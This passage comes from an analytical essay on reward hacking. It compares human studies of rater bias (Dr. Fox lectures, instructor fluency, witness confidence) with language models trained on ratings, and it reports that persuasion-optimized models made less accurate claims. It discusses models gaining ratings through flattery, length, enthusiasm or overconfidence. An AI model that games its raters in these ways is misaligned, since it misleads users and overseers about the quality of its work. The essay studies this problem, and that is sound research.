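Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size but had received different training from OpenAI after the initial stage. The later version shifted listeners' opinions 3.5 points more, slightly above what the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between the versions, so the comparison shows how much later training can matter but not which reward was responsible.

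The researchers' own optimization is easier to interpret. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a listener's mind. Llama models then generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect on new listeners by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o.

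Picking the replies that the reward model scored highest moved real listeners, so its predictions did not consist entirely of private errors. The optimization pressure was modest, since picking the best of 12 uses at most 1.6 nats per reply. Much heavier optimization could still exploit the reward model's private errors, as happened with the summaries.

The same method gained only about 0.6 points with commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform replies, which leaves less variation to select from. Training a model to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations made its claims more accurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The model evidently learned little from copying whole successful conversations about which parts had worked.

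Accuracy seems to have fallen as a side effect. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims added nothing to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Methods that increased persuasion tended to produce more claims, and models that made more claims got a larger share of them wrong. For example, 62 percent of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue from information, compared with 78 percent when it was given other instructions. The selection did not penalize these errors, so they could grow without being rewarded.

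### Persuading a listener and pleasing a rater

Most of the AI persuaders were instructed to persuade but weren't trained against these listeners. The exception was selecting replies with a reward model. None of the AI persuaders that faced the debaters had any such training, so their lead over people doesn't measure what policy optimization adds. A model trained on those listeners' reactions might have increased that lead, or it might have gained little, as the commercial models did.

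Listeners and raters also do different jobs. A listener reports an opinion about a public policy, which the persuader tries to change, whereas a rater judges the work itself, so a model can earn a high rating by leaving the rater's opinions as they were. Flattery is the clearest example, since an assistant that tells a user their business plan is brilliant may earn a high rating without persuading the user of anything new. Persuasion experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how agreement affects ratings. A reader can also give an essay a high mark for being well argued and still reject its conclusion.

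Raters may also be warier than the listeners in the political experiments, who had nothing to gain from resisting a bad argument. The people who judged answers for Wen and colleagues knew that an answer might be wrong and earned more for catching it. The quiz takers were closer to raters because they lost money when they followed a bad argument, and they were the ones who grew harder to persuade.

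The AI's speed matters much less when someone rates finished work. The platform in the contest with experts prevented people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every argument on the spot. A rater who compares two completed answers can't see how long each one took to write. A human writer with enough time can include as many facts as a model does, so a debater's 3 claims per conversation would be a poor estimate of how many the same person could put into an essay.

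## Which findings about human performers understate the effect, and which do not?

A result from human performers can also understate or overstate the effect in a trained model. The size and direction of the error depend mostly on what the original study measured.

### How far people choose to go

Studies of how often people game a rater, or how far they go, understate the effect most, because a policy lacks most of the restraints that people have.

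The formula for the optimal policy shows how large the error can be for the dice experiments. Suppose a policy that reports die rolls starts out naming all six numbers equally often and earns a fifth of a point for each spot it reports, with β equal to 1. At the optimum its average report is 4.1, the same as the human average, so it gets about 23 percent of the possible gain. If the reward rises to one point per spot, the average rises to 5.4 and the policy gets 77 percent, with a KL divergence of only 0.8 nats. People got about the same share whatever the stakes, so their figure would match this policy at the lower reward but fall far short of it at the higher one.

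Human restraint doesn't guarantee that a policy will go further, as the unchanged confidence of Lamparth's Llama model showed.

### Correlations in ordinary work

Many studies correlate a feature with ratings among performers who mostly aren't trying to exploit rater biases. If the slope they find holds beyond the range in which people normally differ, a policy could gain much more in total than anyone in the sample did. But the slope can overstate the bias, because some of the increase in ratings may be deserved, as with SAT essays.

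*Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016) reviewed four decades of research on lively teaching. It cites an average correlation of 0.27, which Feldman calculated from 32 studies, between how enthusiastic students find a teacher and how well they do in the course. If enthusiasm also correlates at 0.5 with the overall rating, and students should give one standard deviation of extra credit for one standard deviation of extra learning, then each standard deviation of enthusiasm raises the rating by 0.5 standard deviations, of which 0.27 is deserved and 0.23 is bias. Treating the whole slope as bias would more than double the estimate of the bias. Under the same assumptions, a lecturer half a standard deviation livelier than average would gain 0.25 standard deviations in total, and a performer three standard deviations livelier would gain 1.5.

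The deserved part is uncertain. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2016) reanalyzed studies comparing student ratings with learning across sections of the same course, and concluded that ratings and learning are essentially unrelated. If they are right, the correlation of 0.27 may be too high.

It may also shrink as displacement grows. Strømsø describes a 2005 experiment by Harp and Maslich in which students did worse on tests of memory and understanding when a lecture on lightning included entertaining but irrelevant details, such as the danger to swimmers and golfers. Harp and Mayer had found the same with written texts in 1998. A performer who keeps adding lively material could therefore lower the quality of the work while its ratings were still rising.

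### The Dr. Fox lecture

In a staged demonstration, the researcher decides how much to change a feature. The result shows how raters respond to one large change, but not how much performers would change the feature on their own.

The most famous demonstration took place in 1970, at a course for American university teachers in the health professions. The organizers introduced a professional actor as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the mathematics of human behavior. He gave a one-hour talk on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", followed by half an hour of discussion. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, had turned a popular article on game theory into a script full of contradictions, invented words and false conclusions, and had coached the actor to deliver it with jokes and lively gestures. They later showed a film of the lecture to two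 more groups.

According to Armstrong (1980), the audiences totaled 55 people, and none realized that the lecture was nonsense. Walker adds that more than 90 percent said it had stimulated their thinking, but that nobody asked them whether they had understood it. Naftulin and colleagues concluded that the actor had seduced his listeners into feeling they had learned something, but they gave no test and had no ordinary lecture for comparison. In a 1984 review of research on student ratings, Marsh quotes a critic who called the study the kind of research "that teachers make fun of" in an introductory methods course.

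Ware and Williams followed with a better experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). They filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, one for each combination of content (26, 14 or 4 teaching points) and delivery (expressive or flat). Irrelevant stories and circular remarks filled the time in the versions with fewer points. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it on 18 items and answered 26 test questions. Nobody introduced the speaker this time, so an impressive biography can't explain the results.

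| Teaching points covered | Rating, expressive | Rating, flat | Test score, expressive | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Expressive delivery raised ratings by 17.5 points on average, or about 1.3 standard deviations. Students gave expressive lectures similar ratings whether they covered 26 content points or 4, although they learned less from the lecture with 4. But expressive delivery also raised test scores by 2.4 questions, so students had some reason to prefer it. Students had the same average test score after the expressive lecture with 4 content points as after the flat lecture with 26.

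A rough calculation can estimate how much of the 17.5-point rating gain from expressive delivery reflects learning and how much is bias. Increasing the number of teaching points from 4 to 26 raised test scores by about 2 questions and ratings by 9.2 points, or 4.5 rating points per question. At that rate, the learning that came with expressive delivery accounts for about 11 of the 17.5 points, which leaves a little over a third as bias. The estimate is fragile because the rate depends on the delivery. Ratings rose by only 1.4 points per question among the expressive lectures, which would make four fifths of the gain bias, but by 13 points per question among the flat ones, which would leave no bias.

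### Students with a reason to pay attention

Later experiments show that the effect depends on the raters' incentives. Williams and Ware offered students money for correct answers but told only half of them about it before the lecture. Marsh and Ware reanalyzed the data in 1982 and found that the questionnaire measured five different things. Among students who expected to be paid, expressive delivery raised only the ratings of the speaker's enthusiasm, while content raised the ratings of knowledge and organization. Among students who didn't expect to be paid, expressive delivery raised all five ratings.

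Marsh, who called the search for biases in student ratings a witch hunt, takes this as evidence that the ratings are valid, since an expressive speaker really is more enthusiastic. Other results are less favorable to students. Strømsø reports that Meier and Feldhusen, who used the same films, found that expressive delivery raised ratings on every part of a more detailed questionnaire, while content raised only the rating of how well the lecturer explained things. Perry, Abrami and Leventhal ran a more realistic experiment, in which a real professor taught students in his own field and they had a week to read about the topic. The effect appeared in only one of four groups, the students who had been promised extra credit but hadn't done the reading.

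A meta-analysis by the same three researchers covered 12 such experiments. Expressive delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a small one on learning, and the reverse was true of content.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, reused the original film and questionnaire. Their students also rated Dr. Fox highly, but when asked directly whether they had learned anything, most said no. Those who already knew some game theory recognized the lecture as meaningless and still found the speaker entertaining. Peer and Babad concluded that the actor had not given anyone an illusion of learning. But Strømsø points out that about 30 percent felt they had learned something, and a catalog of replications, FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, lists the outcome as mixed.

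Peer and Babad's students could say they enjoyed a lecture and separately report that it had taught them nothing. But a rater who only picks the better of two answers has to combine enjoyment and usefulness in one choice, and a reward model trained on such choices can't separate them.

Comparing two answers may also make raters more accurate. Marsh suggests that students can judge a speaker's enthusiasm without a comparison, because they have heard many speakers, but don't know how much content to expect in 20 minutes on an unfamiliar topic. He predicts that they would notice the missing content if they saw both a full lecture and a thin one. An RLHF rater usually sees at least two answers, so the Dr. Fox experiments may overstate how easily a lively style hides a lack of substance. Comparison helps less if both answers leave out the same thing.

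### Fluent instructors

Research on fluency has found the same pattern with less extreme lectures. In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two short videos in which an instructor explained a scientific concept in the same words. In the fluent version she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the halting version she slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember nearly half of the content, and those who saw the halting one expected to remember about a quarter. Both groups remembered roughly a quarter. Students also rated the fluent instructor as better prepared and more effective.

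Unlike the expressive actor, the fluent instructor didn't teach students significantly more, so nearly all of her advantage in ratings looks like bias. But students have little chance to get bored during a very short video, and a halting speaker might do more harm over a whole class. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, therefore used a 22-minute lecture. The fluent version again got higher ratings without consistently better test scores. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, also found that fluency made students more confident in what they had learned but didn't help them learn more.

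*Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* found the link in a real course as well. The students themselves judged how fluent their instructors were, so some may have called an instructor fluent because they already liked the course.

### How strong was the dose?

A staged demonstration understates the effect if a policy moves the feature further than the researchers did, or exploits several other biases at the same time. Researchers rarely report how far they moved the feature in a form that allows this comparison. For example, the standard deviation of 13.6 points behind the figure for expressive delivery measures how much students differed in rating the same lecture, not how the actor compared with other lecturers.

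Suppose the expressive delivery was two standard deviations livelier than an average lecturer's and the flat one two standard deviations duller. The 17.5 points then span four standard deviations, or 4.4 points per standard deviation if the relationship is linear. The actor's expressive style would add 8.7 points to an average lecturer's rating, and a policy that moved three standard deviations above average would gain about 13. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry note that most lecturers fall between the two extremes. In their meta-analysis, films from the University of Manitoba had about twice the effect of Ware and Williams's films, possibly because the Manitoba deliveries differed more in expressiveness.

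A study that tests several amounts of a treatment can show whether the effect levels off. Marsh describes one by Land and Combs, who filmed ten lectures that differed only in how many false starts, halts, redundant words and tangled phrases the teacher's speech contained. Ratings and test scores both improved roughly linearly as the speech became clearer, though this trend cannot continue once the speech has none of these faults.

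### Coached and selected performers

Findings about coached or highly selected people understate the effect least, because coaching and selection already do much of the search that policy optimization does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the AI's lead would have looked twice as large if the human benchmark had been laypeople instead of coached elite debaters.

The amount of coaching makes a big difference to ratings. Marsh cites a meta-analysis by Cohen of experiments in which some lecturers received their students' ratings in the middle of the term. By the end, students rated these lecturers about a third of a standard deviation higher than lecturers who had not received their ratings. The gain was larger when a consultant discussed the ratings with the lecturers. In one experiment with such consultations, students also did better on a standardized final exam, so at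 least part of the gain reflected better teaching.

A third of a standard deviation is a small shift, and a policy could match it with a KL divergence of about 0.06 nats if ratings of its outputs follow a bell curve. The lecturers had one round of feedback and half a term to use it. Perelman's SAT students, who knew exactly which features to change, apparently gained far more. Brief or vague coaching is therefore a poor benchmark for how much people can gain by exploiting rater biases.

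### When confidence stops paying

Some findings about human performers may overstate the effect. Studies in which raters can't check the work often show a large reward for confidence, but raters can penalize that confidence once they learn of errors.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this with courtroom testimony. In their first experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). Students found a witness who claimed to be absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted some doubt. But in half of the versions, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left a room, and in those versions students found the confident witness less credible. In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident. They believed the confident one at first, but switched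 to the other after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) attributes the reversal to judgments of calibration, meaning how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney add that people assume good calibration until they have evidence against it.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how much the result depends on feedback. In their second experiment, 377 people guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs, with help from a fictional advisor. The advisor was either about 95 or about 30 percent confident, and either always right or always wrong. Participants then rated the advisor's credibility from 1 to 5.

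| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free, advisor always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free, advisor always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| None | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Without feedback, advisors gained 0.34 points, or about half a standard deviation, by being confident. Participants moved their guesses 93 percent of the way toward a confident advisor's answer, compared with 60 percent for an unsure one. With free feedback, the inaccurate advisor lost 0.59 points by being confident.

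These figures give a rough estimate of how often people must check answers before overconfidence stops helping an advisor. For an advisor who is right half the time, confidence changes credibility by an average of (0.14 − 0.59)/2, or about −0.22, when someone checks the answer, and by +0.34 when nobody does. Confidence therefore raises the advisor's average credibility until people check about 60 percent of the answers. This estimate treats credibility as an average over separate answers, whereas the participants judged advisors who had been right or wrong five times in a row.

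A third group had to give up one of the lottery tickets they were earning each time they wanted feedback, and they checked much less often, about 22 percent of the time. They checked about 13 percent of a confident advisor's answers and 32 percent of an unsure advisor's, so confidence also protected advisors from scrutiny. Among participants who never asked for feedback, confident advisors were about twice as persuasive as unsure ones, while among those who did, confidence made no difference.

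*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredit poorly calibrated sources but children aged five and six don't, and that adults make less use of calibration when they have to do a second task at the same time. A rater with three minutes per question may be closer to the distracted adults than to a juror. Raters who compare answers from unnamed models also can't tell whether the same source was wrong before, so they can punish overconfidence only if they find the error in the answer in front of them.

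People may also reward moderate confidence more than high confidence. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence. If a policy's raters responded the same way, it would gain nothing by sounding certain, even if nobody caught its mistakes.

### Faces, voices and reputations

Other human findings overstate the effect because they depend on features that barely exist in text. Carpenter's fluent instructor benefited from her posture and eye contact, which a written answer lacks, as well as her smooth speech, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Ware and Williams likewise combined humor and friendliness, which text can convey, with the actor's charisma and physical expressiveness.

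Reputation is an intermediate case. Marsh reports that students rated a short filmed lecture more favorably when researchers had led them to believe the instructor was a good teacher. An RLHF rater usually doesn't know which model wrote an answer, so the model can't benefit from its name, but it can still cite authorities or adopt the tone of an expert. The following table compares each kind of finding with a policy trained on ratings of text.

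| What the study measured | Example | Compared with a trained policy | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often or how far people exploit a rater | Dice rollers who take 23% of the possible gain | Usually much too low | The policy rarely shows the behavior, or the reward is weak |
| A correlation in ordinary work | Enthusiasm among lecturers | Total gain too low, bias possibly too high | The slope levels off or reverses |
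| The response to one staged dose | Dr. Fox; fluent instructors | About right for the same dose and similar raters | The policy exceeds the dose or combines more biases |
| Results of coached or selected performers | Champion debaters | Closest to the policy | The coaching was brief or vague |
| The reward for confidence without feedback | Advisors who are 95% sure | Too high if the policy's raters find errors | The raters can't check either |
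| Effects of face, voice or status | Eye contact and posture | Too high for text | The model speaks aloud or imitates an expert |

### How to judge a new finding

A reader who comes across a new study of human performers can estimate the direction of the error by asking five questions.

1. Did the study measure the slope, the displacement, or the product of the two?
2. Over what range did the feature vary, and could a policy move it further?
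3. Did ratings keep rising over that range, or did they level off or fall?
4. Could the raters check the work, and did they have the chance to learn from their mistakes?
5. Does the feature exist in the model's output, and does it have room to grow?

**Length.** In the SAT study, scores still rose with length among essays of several hundred words, and the longer essays deserved part of that increase. A reader can see that an essay is long but needs more time to judge whether the extra words are useful. Models have plenty of room to add words, as the WebGPT run showed, so the human findings understate the total effect for a reward with an uncorrected preference for length. They don't apply to newer reward models that favor short answers.

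Experiments on lecturers' fluency overstate how much training can raise a language model's ratings through the same kind of fluency. In those experiments, the researchers chose how fluent the lecturers were. Ratings rose steadily as speech became clearer, and students apparently couldn't tell that the fluent instructor had taught them no more than the halting one. But a language model's text contains no false starts or awkward pauses even before policy optimization, so training can't gain much by removing them. The findings are more useful for predicting how a model's polished answer would be rated against an equally good but clumsy answer by a person. Training can increase cheerfulness more than this kind of fluency, as Meta found when it trained a model on users' heart reactions.

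**Confidence.** Sah and colleagues also chose the confidence levels they compared, and these were far apart, at 30 percent and 95 percent. Before training, Lamparth's model already gave its own answers an average probability of 81 percent, so its confidence could rise by at most 19 points. At the rate measured without feedback, that would add only about 0.1 points of credibility on the five-point scale. The comparison is loose because the researchers asked the model for this probability, and its ordinary answers may have sounded more or less certain. If raters can't check the answers, the rate measured in humans may be about right, but the model has little room left to exploit it. If they can, that rate is too high, and greater confidence would lower the model's credibility on the 44 percent of trivia questions it got wrong.
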